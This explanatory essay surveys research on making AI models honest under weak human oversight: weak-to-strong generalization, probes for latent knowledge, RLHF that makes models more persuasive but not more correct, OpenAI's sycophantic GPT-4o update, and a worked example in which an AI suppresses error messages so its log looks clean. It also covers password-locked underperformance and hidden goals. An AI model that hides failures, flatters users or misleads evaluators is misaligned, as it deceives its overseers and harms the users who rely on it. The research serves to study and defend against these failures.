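The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided falsehoods on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person who could search the web. The 58% overstates how well the model did, because "no comment" counts as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

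Lin and colleagues had dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so they might have selected for odd wording that confused it. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse on the original questions, though Lin and colleagues hadn't used those models to select them.

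These models are now five years old, and several released soon afterwards did better, though still much worse than the person. TruthfulQA also can't show whether a model that repeats a superstition knows it is false. Newer test beds are built around cases where the model does know. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used a suite of settings in which models state things they believe to be false. The techniques that worked best were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception.

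### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human labeller with a small language model. The team, at OpenAI, trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, errors included (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a particular task). Finally, they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

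(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

In one experiment with images, the teacher was AlexNet, an old classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the teacher and the student trained on correct labels, or about 42%.

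The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. With plain fine-tuning, the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | close to zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps |
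| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of the performance gap, and plain fine-tuning with unlimited data should produce such a student. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher was right. The real students often agreed noticeably more than that, which shows that they copied some errors. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the labels. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on language questions, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

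Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This surprised the researchers, and it is the opposite of the result on TruthfulQA, where larger models repeated more human misconceptions. One likely reason for the difference is that the text large models learn from is full of human misconceptions but not of a particular small model's mistakes. The students also saw their teachers' errors only during a short period of fine-tuning.

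To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues mixed the student's own opinion into the labels. If f is the student's probability of "yes", w is the teacher's, and f̂ is the student's opinion rounded to 0 or 1, training pulls f towards

(1 − α)·w + α·f̂

If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the student leans towards "no", the student's prediction is rounded to 0. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the training target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or about 23%, so the student can keep its "no". With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made small students slightly worse. The rounding also treats half of each batch as "yes", which suits balanced test sets better than a warehouse with break-ins on 1% of nights.

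### Equal error rates, different errors

Christiano argues that label errors favour copying the labeller only if the model can predict them. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, describing each question by a list of numbers taken from inside a language model. The teacher, which supplied the labels, saw only the first part of the list. The student, which was trained on those labels, saw the whole list and so could reproduce the teacher's judgement exactly. Students trained this way did hardly better than the teacher. The researchers then randomly flipped some correct labels until as many were wrong as in the teacher's set. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves.

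Another experiment combined random and systematic errors by adding random flips to a teacher's labels. The student was nearly as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. Human labels probably contain both kinds, so a student trained on them would get rid of momentary slips but keep the errors that many labellers share, such as neglecting base rates, which an idealised human would avoid.

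In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The share recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to about 5% when training also gave weight to the student's own opinion. A future model that can easily predict human labellers would be in much the same position as these students, so Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic.

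Later theoretical work supports these findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on a student's prediction error, which depend mainly on the teacher's quality and the training objective. It also advises against training the student for too long, because the student then learns the teacher's errors. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting quantities can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

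### Looking inside a model that gives wrong answers

A model trained to give wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. Burns and colleagues found a hint of this with linear probes, which turn a weighted sum of a network's activations (the numbers inside it) into a score. On several language tasks, probes trained on correct answers were right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time after it was fine-tuned on a weak teacher's labels, so training on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to extract.

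In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this with models they had trained to make systematic errors. They put together 12 sets of questions, each with right and wrong answers, and trained the models to give the right answer if the name Alice appeared in the prompt and the wrong one if Bob appeared. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. To judge whether one sentence contradicts another, he looks only for words like "not" and "never". They trained eight base models, of up to 12 billion parameters, on each of the 12 sets, producing 96 quirky models.

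The researchers trained probes on prompts that mention Alice and then applied them to prompts that mention Bob. On Alice's prompts, a probe for "this is true" and a probe for "the model is about to say yes" fit equally well, just as the intended and instrumental policies fit the same correct labels. On Bob's prompts, the two gave different results. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to say.

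A developer might also settle for a warning that a model is responding unusually. Mallen and colleagues recorded how the probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged any prompt that produced a very different pattern. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

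The design gives the probes a considerable advantage. Training taught the model both Bob's errors and, under Alice's name, the right answers, and one word in the prompt shows which to give. At the warehouse, nothing marks a labeller's mistakes, and the developer has no correct version of the same labels to train on.

More recent work uses other kinds of hidden knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by examining the network and by black-box methods. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training an alternate persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of using an outside decoder.

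False labels might also teach a model to be dishonest in general. A forum post, *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, reports a test in which some training examples contained reasoning that a writer was probably female, followed by the conclusion "male". The experimenters then asked the model unrelated questions, including 90 about subjects that the Chinese state censors. Training changed its answers to those 90 by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. This is one negative result, and other ways of training on falsehoods could turn out differently.

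### From easy questions to hard ones

A developer could avoid most faulty labels by training only on questions that people reliably get right. The model would then have to stay honest on questions too hard for people to answer reliably. This resembles Christiano's proposal, with difficulty in place of grammar and tone.

Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, using difficulty ratings based on how often people solve each puzzle. They set the maximum rating for training puzzles between 800 and 1,300. This training improved a model's results on the average puzzle and often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, the model did about as well as it had without the training, or slightly worse. On language questions, adding harder examples generally improved accuracy even though every label was correct, so a lack of hard examples does harm separate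 from that of faulty labels. Large models trained only on easy questions still often did well.

Mallen and colleagues combined both difficulties by training probes on Alice's easiest questions and testing them on Bob's hardest. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The share recovered was higher for more capable base models, which is encouraging, though the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

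Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report a success for this approach in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe only on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

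Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found training on easy questions effective across many datasets. They argue that those datasets were not a hard enough test, because truth was the most prominent feature a method could find.

### Searching for the truth without labels

If labels teach a model to copy labellers, a developer might try to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which relies on a simple property of truth: of a statement and its negation, exactly one is true. It works as follows:

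1. Turn each question into two prompts that differ only in ending with "yes" or "no", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" prompt, and do the same for "no". Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be which word came last.
3. Search for a probe that turns the two sets of activations into probabilities, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", with the lowest average loss.

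The loss for one question is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe gives one of the answers a probability near 0. A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025. The second term penalises a probe that always gives 0.5 and 0.5, which is consistent but has a loss of 0.25.

Properties other than truth also fit this description. Suppose the statement is "there was a break-in last night", and the thief disabled the alarm. A probe for the truth might give 0.95 to "yes" and 0.05 to "no", while a probe for what the guard believes would give 0.05 and 0.95. Both have exactly the same loss because the guard's beliefs are as consistent as the facts, so the formula can't be used to choose between them.

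According to Canavan and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method easily ends up detecting whether a character described in the prompt would agree with a statement, or whether some irrelevant word is present, instead of whether the statement is correct. So a search that uses no labels can still find what a simulated person thinks.

Contrast-consistent probes had mixed results on the quirky models. When fitted to Alice's easy questions, they recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, against 75% for the best method that used labels. The method needs no labels and so is meant to work on all the questions, but when the researchers fitted the probes to all of them, the figure fell to 15%. One advantage was that the probes rarely switched to following the model's output on Bob's prompts, whereas some supervised probes did.

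*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels instead of a probe. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. The version for large datasets has these steps:

1. The model labels every question, and a correction step replaces contradictory labels with the most probable consistent ones.
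2. The procedure splits the questions into groups at random, keeping logically connected ones together.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, and the copy relabels this one. The correction step then runs again.
4. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them and repeats from step 2.

According to Canavan and colleagues, models fine-tuned on such labels have matched models fine-tuned on correct ones when the training sets were small. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation. A set of answers is coherent if the pretrained model assigns the answers a high probability taken together, and the more probable a set is, the shorter its description can be under that model. Choosing the most coherent answers is therefore another way of preferring simple explanations, with simplicity measured by the pretrained model.

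This is a better measure of simplicity than program length because the model has already learned a great deal about the world, but it has also learned a great deal about people. If nearly every guard says 95% when the alarm rings, then "95%" is consistent with the other answers and easy to predict from them. Favouring coherent answers would remove an isolated slip, but it might well keep a misconception that is common throughout the training text.

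Canavan and colleagues built datasets to test how such methods perform when the data contains rival patterns. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, and replaced internal coherence maximisation with a related method that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. In one test, the methods had to identify correct solutions to arithmetic problems when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Less prominent distractions did less harm. Replacing the character's opinion with extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and replacing it with a change of tense by less than 2.

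The result on political statements is more worrying. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political side better than they matched the facts, even though the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. Only one family of combined probes avoided this. Combining several label-free probes, or adding easy labelled questions, sometimes helped in the other tests too, but no method helped reliably.

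The methods also performed poorly when all or nearly all the examples had the same answer. In the test with computer commands, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, as they would be in most real systems, and no method that learned from those examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. When the researchers mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no right answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the arithmetic.

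Contrast-consistent search worked at least as well when every arithmetic solution in its training set was wrong, though subtracting the averages should have removed most of the information about truth. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, some of which might resist distractions better. Their tests suggest that the positive results of 2025 depended partly on convenient data, but don't refute those results.

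### Experiments with an answer key

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, and they often used them for more than scoring. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Training a probe without labels doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", because swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged. Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to choose the direction, and so did Mallen and colleagues when they fitted probes to all their questions.

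A developer can't do any of this when trying to find out whether an AI is breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then fail without anyone knowing until the consequences were catastrophic.

An answer key also restricts the questions to ones that people can answer, in concepts that people use. Text from the web is full of those concepts, so a network trained on it is likely to represent them. The AlexNet experiment partly avoids this problem because the student had learned about images without any labels, but the student still had to sort images into categories that people had defined. None of the experiments required a translation as difficult as putting the warehouse AI's idea of the thief's method into terms the guard could understand.

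These tests can hardly distinguish the idealised human answer from the intended one, because a person who reasoned perfectly would nearly always get a sum or a school science question right. A student model that recovered the whole gap might be reporting what it knows or working out what a flawless person would conclude.

To tell these apart, an experiment needs cases in which the evidence people see points to the wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues describe tests of this sort from 2023, in which Roger and colleagues trained models on cases where several measurements correctly showed an outcome, then checked whether methods could still predict the outcome where the measurements were misleading. However, people can understand how those measurements go wrong. Games might come closer to the harder case, where people can't. A Go program may use patterns that no player has named to judge whether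 a group of stones will survive, and the experimenters can still check its answer by playing the position out.

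## What training on human approval has produced

A strong model can pick up a weak teacher's mistakes by copying its labels. AI companies also train models by having people judge answers instead of writing them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Labellers rate or compare answers that the model has written.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a second network that predicts these judgements.
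3. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

A model trained to copy a labeller repeats an error only where the labeller would have made it, but one trained for high scores tries many answers, and any answer that scores well because of a labeller's mistake becomes more likely. Training can therefore produce answers that exploit people's errors, including answers no labeller would have written. This is another case of the instrumental policy, with approval as the target.

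*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos of its attempts and sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for one grasping it. They approved those attempts, which taught the hand the wrong behaviour.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests (34 on average).

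The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

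None of these 45 people supplied the training signal. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about passages. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because the evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

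| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

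A drop in the evaluators' effort doesn't explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every setting, though the evidence is weakest for programming, where only ten people took part (p = 0.049).

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as starting with one option and ending with the other. Afterwards, they were more consistent and included invented statistics or selected quotations. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same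 problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the harm, not reinforcement learning in general.

They also tried to detect the errors with a probe. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. Probes that detect deliberately planted errors may therefore miss errors that arise in other ways. However, the RLHF model may have had no internal signal that its programs were wrong for a probe to detect.

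### A dispute about the set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their training as ordinary practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training on the reading task, the program cut the passages so short that, according to a check by GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

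Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, so missing text may not fully explain the original result.

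Chandna and colleagues replicated one of the three settings, the programming task, without repeating the part with human evaluators. They found a milder version of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a low limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that confused the students.

Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because hurried people can't check a long passage either. That is a fair description of many labellers, but it means the experiment shows only that training makes a model more persuasive when the model can't find the truth and the reward doesn't depend on it. The replication suggests that a model that could earn the same reward by being right learns to be right, at least on questions where the reward model can see the evidence. In the example of the thief who disables the warehouse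 alarm, the labeller can't see the evidence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading behaviour, and say that it already has in products trained on user feedback. The best-known failure of such training involved GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, and OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

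OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

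The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI has the best access to the evidence and its diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

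OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just added the same kind of signal to the training, so a model that had learned to win such ratings would naturally do well in the trial.

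OpenAI said in its first statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) quotes, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A person may rate a reply highly because it feels reassuring, then regret following its advice a week later. More careful judgement would correct some of these ratings, so this case is closer to that of the labeller who neglects base rates than to that of the thief nobody could have noticed. The company's account concerns tone and behaviour, and doesn't show that the model gave users answers it represented as false.

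OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems such as deception and sycophancy, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it planned to change its training methods to steer models away from flattery.

### When the labeller sees only part of what happened

Users of GPT-4o could read the whole reply they were rating, but a person judging an AI's work on a computer may see only a log or a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards in that case.

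They assume that the labeller sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, O(s) what the labeller sees of it, and B the labeller's belief. If the same events always produce the same observation, ordinary RLHF rewards the model for

G_obs(s) = average of G(s′) over B(s′ | O(s))

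As with Christiano's indirect map, c*, the real events count only through what the labeller sees.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a package called CUDA, which needs them. It can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. With the penalty for a hidden failure set at 1, the possible outcomes are:

| What happens after the drivers install | True value | What the log shows |
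|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | both successes |
| CUDA fails and the log reports it | −4 | drivers installed, then an error |
| CUDA fails and the AI hides it | −5 | drivers installed |
| The AI stops without trying CUDA | 1 | drivers installed |

If CUDA installs half the time, an AI that reports errors openly gets an average value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. One that hides them gets 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, so reporting them openly is better.

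A labeller who sees only "drivers installed" can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or decided to stop. If they think the two are equally likely, they value this log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, while openness still appears to be worth 3.5, so RLHF trains the AI to hide errors. This changes only if the labeller is more than five-sixths sure that such a log hides a failure.

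But a suspicious labeller can also teach the AI to act badly. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so that stopping after the drivers is best, with a value of 1. A labeller who is 90% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure values stopping at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Openly attempting the installation is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, which looks better to the labeller, so RLHF teaches the AI to attempt an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

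Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation, in which the AI makes the labeller overestimate its performance, so that it looks better than the best policy. They call the second overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value to stop the labeller underestimating its performance. They prove that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy shows at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

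Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the labeller reasons perfectly, understands the environment and knows exactly how the AI behaves. If an AI always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors, then whenever the log shows only the drivers, there was a hidden failure. A labeller who knew this would value the log at −5 and see that hiding errors is worth 3.0. But an idealised human who reasons perfectly can still reward concealment if their prior expectations about the AI are wrong.

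### Crediting what the labeller believed

Training could take a labeller's beliefs into account if the developer knew them. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated labellers in four versions of such installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. A variant that used the labeller's exact beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck.

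The failure occurred in the first example above, where CUDA installs successfully half the time. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI has switched off error messages, so the developer can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from the labeller's feedback. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with error messages switched off, and undervalues ordinary success enough to keep that average the same, fits the feedback as well as the correct one does. An AI that maximises it will hide its errors, even though the developer has modelled the labeller correctly.

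Lang and Forré develop the idea in their 2025 paper. People don't hold probabilities over complete courses of events, so the paper describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot hand has grasped the ball. Then

true value = sum over features of (how strongly it is present × how much the labeller likes it)

feedback = sum over features of (how strongly the labeller believes it is present × how much they like it)

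Suppose, with invented figures, that the labeller values a grasp at 10 points and closeness to the ball at 1. They watch the misleading video, believe the hand is both close to the ball and grasping it, and give 11 points. Ordinary training credits all 11 points to a hand that is merely close. A developer who knows what the labeller believed can instead credit them to a grasp and closeness together. On another video, the labeller correctly sees only closeness and gives 1 point. The developer can now work out that a grasp is worth 10 points and that the hand in the first video should have received only 1.

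Working out a labeller's true values from their feedback requires enough variety in what they believe. If they think they see a grasp whenever the hand is close, the developer can't tell whether they like the grasp or the closeness. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the labeller believes they have seen.

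In practice nobody can write down all of a labeller's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré suggest using a more flexible model that can represent the labeller's true beliefs and values without matching them exactly. The features would come from a capable AI's internal representations. A second, adapted AI would infer from the observations what the labellers think happened, and should miss whatever they miss.

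The proposal uses a prediction of human error to correct the error, whereas a human simulator gives that prediction as its answer. But the proposal assumes that a linear map can translate the AI's features into the human's. Research on interpreting networks partly supports this assumption for many familiar concepts, but Christiano worried that the translation might be very complicated for a much more capable AI. Lang and Forré describe the adapted second model as the most speculative part of the scheme, and they present the whole scheme as a preliminary idea for others to test.

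### Training for honesty directly

Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the labeller question the AI about what it did. In the installation example, an honest answer to "Did CUDA fail?" would supply the information missing from the log. This works only if the AI is honest, so some researchers train for honesty separately.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, compared ways of doing this in five settings. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Techniques could use general examples of honesty, but not examples from the test settings or anything that required knowing the right answers there. The comparison therefore tested whether honesty carries over from cases people can check to cases they supposedly can't.

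In one of the five settings, the model plays a role that gives it a reason to lie. The other four work as follows:

| Setting | What the model lies about | How the researchers knew |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt suggests that the user wants to cause harm | facts about the world | the model answers the same question correctly when the prompt is neutral |
| The prompt lacks a password | mathematics | the model does much better when the password is present |
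| The prompt contains an instruction in a simple cipher | its own instructions | the model follows such instructions but denies knowing about them |
| The model has a hidden goal | its own aims | researchers had trained the goal into it |

On average, the models were honest 27% of the time without any intervention. The best training method paired prompts that encouraged deception with honest replies, which raised the figure to 52%. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. These are large gains from unrelated examples, but about a third of the answers were still dishonest. More complicated methods, such as steering the network's internal activations, did worse.

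Lie detection was harder to improve. Simply asking a model whether its own earlier statement was true gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking a version trained for honesty gave 0.88.

Some of the "lies" are debatable, because a model without its password might believe its wrong answers. To check, the researchers let the model continue the conversation in the user's place. It described 77% of the wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of the right ones. That is some evidence, though far from proof, that the model doesn't believe its wrong answers. In the harm setting, the researchers forced the model to begin its reply with an opening bracket, because otherwise it would often have refused to answer. They take no position on whether a wrong answer is the better choice when the model can't refuse.

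The cipher setting is meant to imitate an AI that has information its overseers lack. But the cipher only shifts each letter by 19 places, so a person who reasoned perfectly would soon decode the instruction, and the idealised human answer would be the same as the honest one. In the hidden-goal setting, the two answers could differ, because a single conversation may not contain enough evidence for anyone to infer the model's goal. Wang and colleagues describe this setting as especially fraught, since it depends on a model's knowledge of itself. None of the four settings in the table includes questions about anything in the outside world for which people have no concept.
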